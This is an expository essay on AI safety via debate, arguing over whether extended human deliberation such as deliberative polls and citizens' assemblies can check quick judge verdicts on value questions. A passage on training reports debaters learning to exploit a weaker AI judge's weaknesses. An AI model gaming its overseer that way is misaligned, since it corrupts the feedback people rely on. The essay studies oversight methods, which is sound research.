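# Extended deliberation as a reference standard for quick AI debate verdicts

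## Why AI debates on value questions need an outside standard

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which argued better for the truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Experimenters have so far tried it mostly on questions with known answers, because they can't otherwise count how often the judge picks the right side.

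Questions of value have no answer key against which to check a debate's verdict. Whether a country should lower its voting age, for example, depends partly on facts and partly on what people care about. A judge who has just read two AI systems arguing about it may give a confident verdict that she would drop after a weekend's thought. One proposed remedy is to compare such quick verdicts with the views people reach after long, well-informed deliberation. Deliberation also has faults, though, so using it as the standard needs justification.

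### From question to verdict

As a running example, suppose the game that Irving and colleagues describe is played over whether the country should lower the voting age from 18 to 16. The judge is an ordinary adult with about ten minutes to spare. That is realistic, since sessions with human judges averaged about 11 minutes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked each debater for three turns of at most 100 words, or about 600 words of reading in total.

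1. Both AI systems receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. In the original game the systems choose freely and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so here one system has to argue for 16 and the other for 18.
3. The systems take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The system arguing for 16 might open with the point that people of that age already work and pay tax. Its opponent might reply that few of them do.
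4. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner. A suggested instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One system's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each system aims to make its own win as likely as possible.

A person can use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer. A more ambitious use is to train the model with the verdict as a reward. Copies of the model debate each other many thousands of times, and each verdict is used to adjust the model towards whatever won. People cannot judge that many debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Once training ends, the developer can skip the debate and take the answer the model gives at step 2. A ten-minute verdict on the voting age would therefore help shape what the model later tells other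 people about voting ages, and perhaps about many other things.

Such a short exchange could be enough, the argument goes, because a good debate follows a single line. Suppose the system arguing for a voting age of 18 claims that sixteen-year-olds would merely copy their parents' votes. Its opponent cites a survey against this, the first system disputes the survey's method, and the dispute narrows to something the judge can check. Dozens of other considerations never come up, but if both debaters are strong and each picked its best line, the outcome on that line is evidence about the rest. The argument assumes that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

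The argument for debate draws on an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let H be a judge who can check simple statements in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and let q be the question. Alone, the judge can settle only H(q). With an adviser who supplies evidence x, she can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is evidence that convinces her". Adding an opponent who may give any reply y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an opening argument that survives every reply". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class is thought to be far larger than what the judge could handle alone.

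The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explicitly states the field's usual premise that a function f encodes people's true preferences and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. On the voting age, f would return 16 or 18, but nobody has a way to look up which.

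### Scoring a debate with and without an answer key

Debates are easy to score when the right answer is known. In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs each claimed that an image showed a particular digit, then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose the pixels. Irving and colleagues could calculate both figures only because every image had a label giving the correct digit. Rahman and colleagues also scored debates against known answers, using human judges and 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it.

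In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They gathered 300 such questions and kept the 145 on which the models held the same position when the wording changed. They report that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, but they could measure persuasion by how often each debater won.

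Most policy disputes involve both factual and value questions. In a debate about lowering the voting age to sixteen, whether younger voters turn out is a factual question, and a researcher could score a judge on it. How much a sixteen-year-old's claim to a say should count against worries about maturity is a value question. A judge could get every factual step right, and the researcher would still have no way to score the verdict.

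One response is to keep debate away from value questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), largely the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sketches the argument a developer would need in order to claim that debate training had made a system safe. It restricts the system to research questions that involve no value judgements. That restriction seems sensible for an AI research assistant, but it doesn't help with a general assistant that members of the public ask about voting ages. Irving and colleagues had listed moral questions with biased judges among the experiments still to do, and remarked that a person could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions.

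### Why the verdict alone is hard to interpret

In a hypothetical experiment, a teacher, a party activist and a man with no interest in politics read the same debate, and all decide that the case for a voting age of 16 won. The teacher followed the exchange about parental influence, and it answered her main worry. The activist, whose party expects to gain from young voters, would have picked 16 before reading the debate. The third judge liked how the last statement sounded. The experimenter records the same verdict for all three, and each verdict produces the same reward in training.

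How often each of these happens is uncertain, and the evidence is uneven. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes instead of by its logic. Haste might make this bias worse, which would affect ten-minute verdicts. Of the studies they cite, two found that time pressure affects belief bias and one did not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone who has neutral prior beliefs and does not know which side the untrusted model favours, but few adults are neutral on a question such as who should vote.

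The claim that party loyalty decides verdicts in AI debates is still an inference. Rahman and colleagues compared judges by their beliefs about COVID-19, not by their politics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges who accepted the scientific consensus and for those who doubted it, so strong prior beliefs did not stop people from learning, at least about facts. We can't tell from this whether the activist would change her mind on a question where no fact could prove her wrong.

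There is more direct evidence that the debate format and the debaters affect the verdict. In the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the model that spoke second in each round had a marked advantage, and models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the position they already leaned towards. The judge was also a language model, so human judges might behave differently. Still, if a verdict on the voting age depends on who spoke last, or on which side the stronger debater favoured, it is a poor guide to anyone's values.

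Researchers can catch some of these faults without an answer key, for example by rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed and checking whether the verdict changes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a related example from hiring. No one knows for certain whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on whether the name on the résumé sounds white or African American, and an experimenter can test whether it does. Such checks rule out only particular errors, so a verdict can pass all of them and still be one the judge would reject on reflection.

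Asking more people for quick verdicts may not make the result much more reliable. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent judges who are each a little more likely to be right than wrong is much more reliable than any one of them. But if each judge is a little more likely to be wrong, the majority is less reliable than a single judge. Hurried judges who share a prejudice will also tend to agree, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving notes that both UK AISI's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

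An outside standard matters more once debaters are trained, because training rewards whatever wins. According to Irving and Askell, debate would remove strong judges' biases and extend their reasoning, but it would make weak judges' biases worse. They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two outcomes, but they call this only an intuition and do not know which side of it people fall on. Carro and colleagues, reviewing other teams' work from 2026, report that debaters trained against a weaker AI judge on mathematics improved the judge's accuracy but also learned to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers can detect this in mathematics by checking against correct answers, but they would need another standard for a question such as the voting age.

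### The reference standard in medicine

Medicine has long had a similar problem. A doctor who suspects strep throat can get a rapid test result within minutes. To learn how accurate the rapid test is, researchers use it on many patients and also send a throat swab from each to a laboratory, which tries to grow strep bacteria from it over a day or two. The laboratory culture is the reference standard, meaning the best available measure of the right answer, which researchers use to check cheaper or faster tests.

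The culture can be wrong too. A badly taken swab can miss an infection. Some healthy people carry the bacterium, and if one of them has a sore throat from a virus, the culture will correctly come back positive but still mislead the doctor about the cause. Researchers who compare the two tests usually count a disagreement against the rapid one, although the culture is occasionally the one that is wrong. Agreement can also mislead them, since both tests will be wrong if they rely on the same bad swab.

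In this proposal, the quick verdict corresponds to the rapid test and extended deliberation to the culture, and all the same difficulties apply. A deliberating group and a pair of AI debaters might rely on the same slanted account of what happened in countries that lowered the voting age, and their agreement would then mean little. As with the healthy carrier, a deliberation may accurately record what people think after a weekend of discussion, when we want to know what they would still accept after adequate information and careful thought. This is called reflective endorsement, and philosophers disagree about what it requires.

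### What Irving and Askell proposed

The idea of checking debate judges against slower thought goes back at least to Irving and Askell, whose paper urged social scientists to study the human side of AI safety. They defined human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after correcting for reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They argued that asking people directly will often fail to reveal these values, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can only do so much reasoning in a short time. The right answer to some questions also depends on the customs of a particular community.

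Irving and Askell therefore suggested imagining a person without these limits, who has all the knowledge in the world, has been told her biases so that she can avoid them, and can think for as long as she likes. On this definition, an AI system is aligned if it acts on "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, but a more exact name for what the person would then hold is her full-consideration attitude. No experiment can observe this attitude, since nobody has unlimited information or time.

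To tell good judges from bad ones, Irving and Askell proposed comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, with those of "people given more time to think", or with known expert judgment. The proposal to use deliberation as a reference standard comes from the second option. But they meant it only as a way to select judges, and said little about how people should use the extra time. In one of their own trial debates, on quantum computing, they asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes. UK AISI says Irving and Askell's paper inspired its list of open problems about human judgment.

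The suggestion is awkwardly circular, as Irving and Askell recognized. They wanted filters that work without an independent source of truth, but admitted that researchers need such a source to test the filters in experiments. Researchers could show that people with more time judge factual debates better, and then trust them on value questions such as the voting age. That assumes good judgment carries over from facts to values, and Irving and Askell list whether judging ability transfers between domains as an open question.

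More fundamentally, Irving and Askell thought it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cited Robert Sugden's objection to picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing a judge's biases about the voting age may not reveal a settled opinion. She might arrive at 16 by one course of reflection and at 18 by another. The medical comparison is weaker here, because the bacterium is either in the throat or not. Irving and Askell also expected disagreement between people and between cultures to survive any amount of reflection. If so, the right reference for a divisive question may be a spread of opinion rather than a single answer. They wrote mainly about the values of one individual, which they considered hard enough, whereas most organised deliberation involves groups.

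Researchers can observe a deliberated view, which is the view a person or group actually reports after extended, structured deliberation. They have three main ways to obtain one. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again in private. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery learn about an issue, discuss it and vote on joint recommendations, usually over several weekends. In structured individual reflection, a person works alone through information, arguments and their own reasons in set steps before answering.

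## What it means to endorse a view on reflection

How useful deliberated views are as a reference standard depends on how close they come to people's full-consideration attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. In *Deliberative Distortions* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues, political scientists who study deliberative polls, define these attitudes precisely enough to use in calculations. They needed the definition to judge whether discussion improves or warps people's opinions.

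### Measuring the distance

Luskin and colleagues treat an attitude to a policy as a point A on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. On the voting age, let 0 mean firmly for keeping it at 18 and 1 mean firmly for lowering it to 16. Each person also has a full-consideration attitude, A*, which they take by definition to be the attitude that best fits her own values and interests. The appropriateness of her present attitude is its closeness to A*:

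appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

It equals 1 when the two attitudes coincide and 0 only when they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose a woman's full-consideration attitude is 0.7. Straight after a ten-minute AI debate she reports 0.4, so her appropriateness, which is 1 minus the distance between the two, is 0.7. After a weekend of deliberation she reports 0.6, and her appropriateness rises to 0.9. Had she reported 1.0 after the weekend, it would have been 0.7, the same as after the debate, even though 1.0 is on the side she would finally take and 0.4 is not. Because a debate verdict names a winner, anyone using this measure has to decide whether it matters how close she is to her full-consideration attitude or only whether she is on the same side.

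The definition separates an attitude from the knowledge behind it. Two people with the same A* who both report 0.6 have equally appropriate attitudes, even if one has read the research and the other guessed. Someone who starts close to her full-consideration attitude may deliberate for a weekend without changing her opinion, although she will have better grounds for it. How much opinions change therefore doesn't measure how well a deliberation worked.

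Group averages can also hide individual errors. If two people have full-consideration attitudes of 0.2 and 0.8 and both report 0.5, their average is exactly right, but each is off by 0.3. Luskin and colleagues compare the spread of opinion as well as the average, which would expose this error but not a swap. If the first person reported 0.8 and the second 0.2, the average and the spread would both be correct, but each person's appropriateness would be only 0.4.

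All these figures are invented. Luskin and colleagues assume that A* exists and use it only as a "conceptual touchstone". That is enough for a theory of deliberation, but a researcher who wants to check debate verdicts has only two observed numbers, 0.4 and 0.6, and cannot calculate which is closer to A*. She needs an argument that 0.6 is likely to be closer, and first she needs to know what "unlimited reflection" involves.

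### What the reflection would consist of

The philosopher John Rawls held that people justify their moral views by bringing their judgments and general principles into agreement, a state he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person should start from considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. A party activist whose party expects to win young votes would fail the last condition.

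Suppose the woman is confident that a sixteen-year-old who pays tax should have a say in how the government spends it. She might explain this with the principle that every taxpayer should have a vote. But ten-year-olds pay sales tax on sweets, and she doesn't want them to vote. She could require voters to understand the choice, but then she would have to ask whether she is willing to apply that requirement to adults. She keeps revising either the principle or her judgments until they fit. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she only makes her existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured but doubted anyone could ever complete, she also considers every plausible rival principle and the arguments for and against each, and may end up changing her mind completely.

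This is a standard for one person. Other people can help by raising cases she would have missed, but in principle she could find those in a library. Some philosophers have tried to involve the public in the method. For their work on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed members of the public and revised their own theory in response to the interviewees' intuitions and theories. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this expects too much of public opinion. She would take from the public only their judgments about particular cases, which are less likely than a philosopher's to reflect a favourite principle, and let the philosopher weigh them against principles. On her account, a deliberative poll could supply material for reflective equilibrium, but its results would not themselves be a reflective equilibrium.

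Full-information theories start from a hypothetical question instead. In a 1979 book, the philosopher Richard Brandt tied a person's good to what she would desire if she were fully informed. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati attacks such theories, describes this informed self as an "Ideal Advisor" and asks what it would want the actual person to pursue. It matters that the informed self gives advice rather than just setting an example, because she would have no use for a briefing on voting ages that she already knows everything in, but would surely tell her uninformed counterpart to read one. Michael Smith similarly bases what people have reason to do on the advice of their fully rational selves, and he expects fully rational people to agree. Each person still has her own advisor, and conversation is only one way of becoming informed. The full-consideration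 attitude is closely related to these theories.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, made discussion part of the standard. He imagined an "ideal speech situation" in which people make and answer every argument, and everyone weighs them all without coercion. For Habermas, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion. A person thinking alone can't meet this standard, because she can't accept a norm on other people's behalf. Luskin and colleagues instead treat the ideal as the unattainable top of a range, with most everyday conversation near the bottom, and they hold that discussion should improve each participant's own attitude. They even count solitary deliberation as a discussion in a group of one.

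The choice of account affects which methods can serve as a reference. Habermas's account rules out structured individual reflection, however careful it is. On Brandt's account, a well-briefed person reflecting alone may come closer to a view she would endorse on reflection than someone in a small group who is anxious to be liked. An AI debate ends in one judge's verdict, so a standard for individuals is the more natural place to start.

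### The argument for deliberation as a proxy

The case for using deliberated views in place of full-consideration attitudes has to rest on an argument such as this:

1. There is a fact about what a given person would endorse after full consideration.
2. Information and open-minded weighing of arguments move people towards it.
3. Real deliberation supplies enough of both.
4. Deliberated views therefore lie closer to what people would endorse than quick verdicts do.

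The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "enough." The judge of an AI debate also receives information and hears arguments, possibly from debaters who know far more than any expert on a weekend panel. Deliberation therefore has to supply more or better material than the debate did, or more chance to think about it, and the weekend's other effects must not push people away from A* by more than these advantages move them toward it.

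### Is there a fact to get closer to?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind full information theories as a "birds-eye point of view". A person with this view would know what each of her possible lives would be like, and would take in all the points of view she would have while living them. Rosati and David Sobel both doubt that these points of view would combine into a single coherent one, and Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable.

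In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of alternatives. Some knowledge of what a life is like may come only from living it, so an adviser who hasn't lived it is not fully informed. If she lives her possible lives one after another and remembers them all, she reaches the later ones knowing too much to experience them as an ordinary person would. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers the memories at the end, the judgments she formed in different lives may contradict each other, with nothing to settle which should prevail. To advise on the voting age, she might need to know what it is like to be sixteen, politically engaged and unable to vote, and what it is like to be sixteen and relieved to have no part in an election.

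Gwern replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never err, a standard no ethical system could meet. Two of the theses that Gwern surveys reply differently. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that she could judge a life well from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. These replies seem good enough for present purposes, because no reference standard is perfect and forming an attitude to one policy demands much less of the adviser than ranking whole lives. But they make the target less exact, since an adviser who is allowed to be imprecise may not have a single number to report.

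The desires of our informed selves may also lack authority over us. Murphy (1999) attributes this objection to Rosati, and reports Sobel's objection that the limitations we imagine away help to shape our capacity to value things at all. If someone told the woman that a version of her with boundless knowledge had lost interest in who votes, she could reasonably answer that this was no longer her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account by counting a person's ideals about who to be as part of her present motivation, so her informed self would have to take account of them. This answers the objection that the informed self is a stranger, but it doesn't settle what happens when a person's ideals conflict.

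In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out that where reflection ends may depend on the path it takes. A person might finish with different values if she read the same books and had the same experiences in a different order. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it helped her see more clearly. Whether her "idealized self" is an altruist then depends on whether the reflection includes that novel.

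Carlsmith raises two objections to the obvious remedy of letting her choose how to reflect. The person may be torn about this too, and her present preferences about reflection would be beyond criticism, although they could be as mistaken as any others. Leaving the choice to her idealized self is circular, since we would first need to know how to idealize her. It also rules out very few procedures, since someone brainwashed by one may well approve of it afterwards.

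Rawls accepted that the course of a person's reflection might affect where they end up, and that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person, but he set the question aside. Carlsmith is less pessimistic than his examples suggest. Different paths might converge, and if they don't, the results may still share patterns. For example, few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium. The idea of endorsing a view on reflection could also be useful despite having borderline cases, just as "bald" clearly applies to some people even though it is vague for others.

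A quick verdict and a deliberated view can sometimes be compared even when the full-consideration attitude depends on the path. Suppose the woman's full-consideration attitude could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.8, depending on the path. Her quick verdict was 0.4 and her deliberated view 0.6. Every possible endpoint lies above their midpoint, 0.5, so the deliberated view is closer whichever path she takes. If the endpoints ran from 0.3 to 0.8, some would be nearer the quick verdict and others nearer the deliberated view, so there would be no fact about which of the two was closer. The argument therefore works without a single A*, provided that the possible endpoints all fall on the same side of the midpoint. Researchers can't observe the endpoints, but they can look for signs of path dependence by having similar people deliberate more than once.

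### Do information and open-minded weighing help?

In simple cases, new information gives people good reason to change their minds. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The man wants a drink and the woman wants a happy marriage, and the information each lacks at first would correct a mistake about how to get it. Many opinions about the voting age could be mistaken in the same way. Someone who opposes lowering it to sixteen only because she believes that sixteen-year-olds would copy their parents' votes has good reason to reconsider if she learns that they wouldn't.

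Unlike a mistake about means, a conflict between a person's own ends may remain after she learns every relevant fact. The woman may care about both giving young people a say and keeping immature voters out, and the facts could leave her unsure how much weight to give each aim. Carlsmith suspects that idealization looks attractive partly because people confuse it with correcting mistakes about means. Defining A* as the attitude that best fits a person's values has a similar weakness, because it presupposes that she has a settled set of values.

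The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by Gwern, explains why this matters with the example of a watch. People check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch happened to show, there would be no reason to check. Likewise, improving the conditions for reflection makes sense if reflection tracks something independent of it. If reflection instead creates the values people report, it is harder to explain why a judgment formed over a weekend with good information should count for more than one formed in ten minutes without it. The factual part of a policy question has an independent truth, so the usual reason for wanting more information still applies. For the rest, the best available reason may be that most people, when asked, would rather trust their informed and unhurried judgment. That is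 a fact about their present preferences and could vary from person to person.

A sceptic might object that deliberation suits questions of fact better than conflicts of value. A group can look up how many sixteen-year-olds vote where they are allowed to. But if one member thinks that the people who will live longest with a decision should help to make it, and another thinks that voting requires some experience of adult life, no statistic will settle their disagreement. According to Luskin and colleagues, however, participants may come to see their own values and interests more clearly, and how a policy would serve them. Each could then move closer to her own A* without moving closer to the other person's view. The objection is therefore stronger against a standard based on agreement, such as Habermas's, than against one based on individual attitudes.

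The evidence that careful thought removes errors of judgment is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Extended deliberation might therefore share the order effects that researchers have found in AI debates, which would make it less useful for catching them. A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer that people who know about such effects can allow for them, though the philosophers' expertise doesn't seem to have helped them. However, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. The strength of this link depends on how one defines a good argument, and a correlation can't show that the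 reasoning itself changed people's minds.

Partial information can also lead people the wrong way. Someone who would eventually settle on 0.7 might drop to 0.2 on a Saturday spent mostly on the risks, then recover on Sunday. The premise is safest as a claim that balanced information helps on average, not that every extra hour helps.

### Does real deliberation supply enough?

Luskin and colleagues reserve the word "deliberation" for discussion in which participants exchange relevant arguments and information, the material is wide-ranging and not all on one side, people respond to what others say, and they reconsider their own attitudes seriously and even-handedly. Few conversations come close, because people mostly talk to others like themselves, know little about policy and avoid disagreement. So a dinner conversation about the voting age would make a poor reference, however long it lasted.

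Organisers design deliberative polls to do better, but discussion can still change attitudes in two ways. Participants may weigh the merits, which should bring them closer to their full-consideration attitudes, or they may respond to social pressure, for example by agreeing with a confident neighbour to avoid a quarrel. Either can move an attitude from 0.4 to 0.6. Luskin and colleagues found little sign of the group-wide distortions that strong social pressure would be expected to cause, but this is only indirect evidence that people got closer to A*.

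They are also modest about the size of the benefit. They think a few days of discussion are unlikely to cancel out a lifetime of selective news, social inequality or plain inattention. The conclusion doesn't require that, since a deliberated view can be far from A* and still be closer than the quick verdict. But if the deliberated view and the verdict are close together, or if the debate itself provided plenty of good information, the advantage could be too small for a disagreement between them to count heavily against the verdict. Experiments can do more to test this premise than the others, and it will hold for some deliberations and fail for others.

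### Recording disagreement that survives reflection

People who reflect well may still disagree, and the reference standard should record that disagreement. Suppose the question is whether the voting age should be 16, and 60 people out of 100 finish at 0.8 while the other 40 finish at 0.2. The average, 0.56, looks like mild support, but nobody holds that view and the group is deeply divided. The record should give the whole distribution, with each person's answer before and after the deliberation.

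The reference standard should keep each member's own views separate from any decision the group makes. Members of a citizens' assembly may vote to trial voting at 16 in local elections because everyone can accept it. Luskin and colleagues observe that a compromise presupposes that people's underlying attitudes have not converged. The assembly's recommendation is useful evidence of what members would accept as a group, but it doesn't show what each of them endorses.

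The record should also include people's reasons. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests asking where two people's reflections diverged. They may have started from different considered judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. If one never heard an argument that moved the other, the researcher should present it to her and ask again. If both have heard all the arguments and neither can find a fault in the other's reasoning, Scanlon would allow that their views may be equally justified. A debate verdict for either side would then match the views of some reflective people but not others, so the researcher should report how many agree with it instead of marking it right or wrong.

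The same applies to a single person who reflects more than once. If the woman reports 0.3 after one well-run deliberation and 0.7 after another, and can find no mistake in either, the record should include both figures. Averaging them to 0.5 would make her look neutral, when she was persuaded in opposite directions on the two occasions.

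## How extended deliberation produces a considered view

A researcher collecting such records has to choose a procedure. Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and structured individual reflection all give people information and time to think, but they produce different kinds of answers, and only some are comparable to one judge's verdict on an AI debate.

### The deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford University in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, and lists four large American ones with between 393 and 962 participants. One of the four, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. *Is Deliberation an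 Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the voters from a nationally representative panel that it had built by random sampling.
2. Before seeing any material, each voter rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. The organisers gave everyone a booklet and short videos with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked these for balance.
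4. The voters joined randomly assigned groups of about 13 and kept the same group all weekend. A trained moderator took each group through the arguments in the booklet, asked for others, and tried to give no hint of a personal opinion. Nobody voted or raised a hand.
5. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of competing experts in front of the whole gathering.
6. Just before leaving, everyone answered the original questions again in confidence. All but three of the 526 got this far.

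Each of the five issue areas had both small-group and expert sessions, and each session lasted 90 minutes. If each area had one session of each kind, that makes 15 hours in all, or about 19 minutes for each of the 47 proposals. This is not much longer than the 11 minutes that Rahman and colleagues' judges spent on an AI debate. The comparison understates the poll's deliberation a little, because what people learn about one immigration proposal helps them with the next, and they also had meals and three nights to think. Still, a researcher who wanted a strong reference on the voting age would do better to spend most of a weekend on it than to include it among 47 proposals.

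### The citizens' assembly

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of a citizens' assembly have to produce a joint recommendation. British Columbia's assembly, which Fishkin and colleagues give as an example, had about 160 members and met on successive weekends before making its recommendation. A citizens' jury is a smaller version in which up to about two dozen people try to reach a consensus.

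An assembly on the voting age might spend its first weekend learning how elections work and what happened in countries that lowered the age. Over the following weekends, members would question experts and campaigners, talk in small groups, draft proposals and vote on the wording. By then they may have changed the question, for example by recommending votes at 16 on condition that schools teach more about politics. That is a sensible proposal, but it doesn't show who won a debate over whether the age should be 16 or 18.

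Luskin and colleagues point out that the need to agree can also affect the discussion itself. Someone who knows the group must produce a joint text may hold back an objection she would have raised in a deliberative poll. A researcher could hand out a confidential questionnaire after the final vote to recover members' own opinions, but members would still have formed those opinions while negotiating.

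### Structured individual reflection

A judge working alone, without a group or moderator, can use many of the same materials. In a debate on the voting age, she might read the briefing booklet, write out the best case for each side, and send questions to experts. She might then test her reasons on altered cases, as in reflective equilibrium. After leaving the question for a day, she would answer it again. She can spend as many hours on this as she is willing to give.

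Experiments on solitary reflection can be far shorter. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited academics by email and had them judge moral puzzles online. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to imagine other versions of the puzzle or other ways of describing it. This half had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. They had no briefing and no experts to question.

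### What each result can be compared with

Solitary reflection produces one person's judgment, so a researcher can compare it directly with that person's quick verdict. If a teacher picks 16 after a debate and 18 after a weekend of reflection, her two answers conflict, and one must be further from what she would finally endorse. Comparing her quick verdict with someone else's reflection would be much less informative, since the two people may want different things.

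A deliberative poll produces hundreds of private answers. Suppose 58% of participants end up favouring a voting age of 16. A judge who picked 18 agrees with the other 42%, and nothing in the result suggests that she would change her mind. The researcher should instead compare the poll with the average verdict of many judges from the same population. If only 35% of the judges favour 16 after the debate, then the debate or the poll is moving people in a way that the other does not. If a judge also attends the poll, however, the researcher can compare her verdict with her own final answer.

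An assembly's recommendation is harder to compare with a judge's verdict. It is a single text that 160 people could accept, so one judge's disagreement with it means very little. The majority verdict of many judges is the closest match, but only a loose one, because the judges never had to bargain with one another.

### What happened in America in One Room

NORC recruited a comparison group of 844 voters from the same panel. They answered essentially the same questionnaire twice, over roughly the same period, but without a briefing or discussions. Their opinions barely changed, so that month's news can't easily explain the changes in Dallas.

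Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned the same way as its extreme members. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, and 20 when compared with the comparison group's changes. The averages for six of the proposals show how the gaps changed.

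| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
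| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

In all six cases, both parties' averages moved in the same direction rather than toward each other, and the gap narrowed when the party with further to go moved more. On refugees, Republican support for admitting fewer fell from 65% to 34%, while Democrats became more opposed. On the bond for newborns, which a Democratic presidential candidate had made a centrepiece of his campaign, Democratic support fell from 62% to 21%. The Green New Deal is one of the few proposals on which the gap grew, because support fell more among Republicans than among Democrats.

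The people with the strongest opinions changed their views too. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.49 afterwards, and the most extreme Democrats and Republicans ended closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement is unavoidable, since a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But the extreme members of the comparison group faced the same limit, and the narrowing remained significant on all 26 proposals after Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for their changes.

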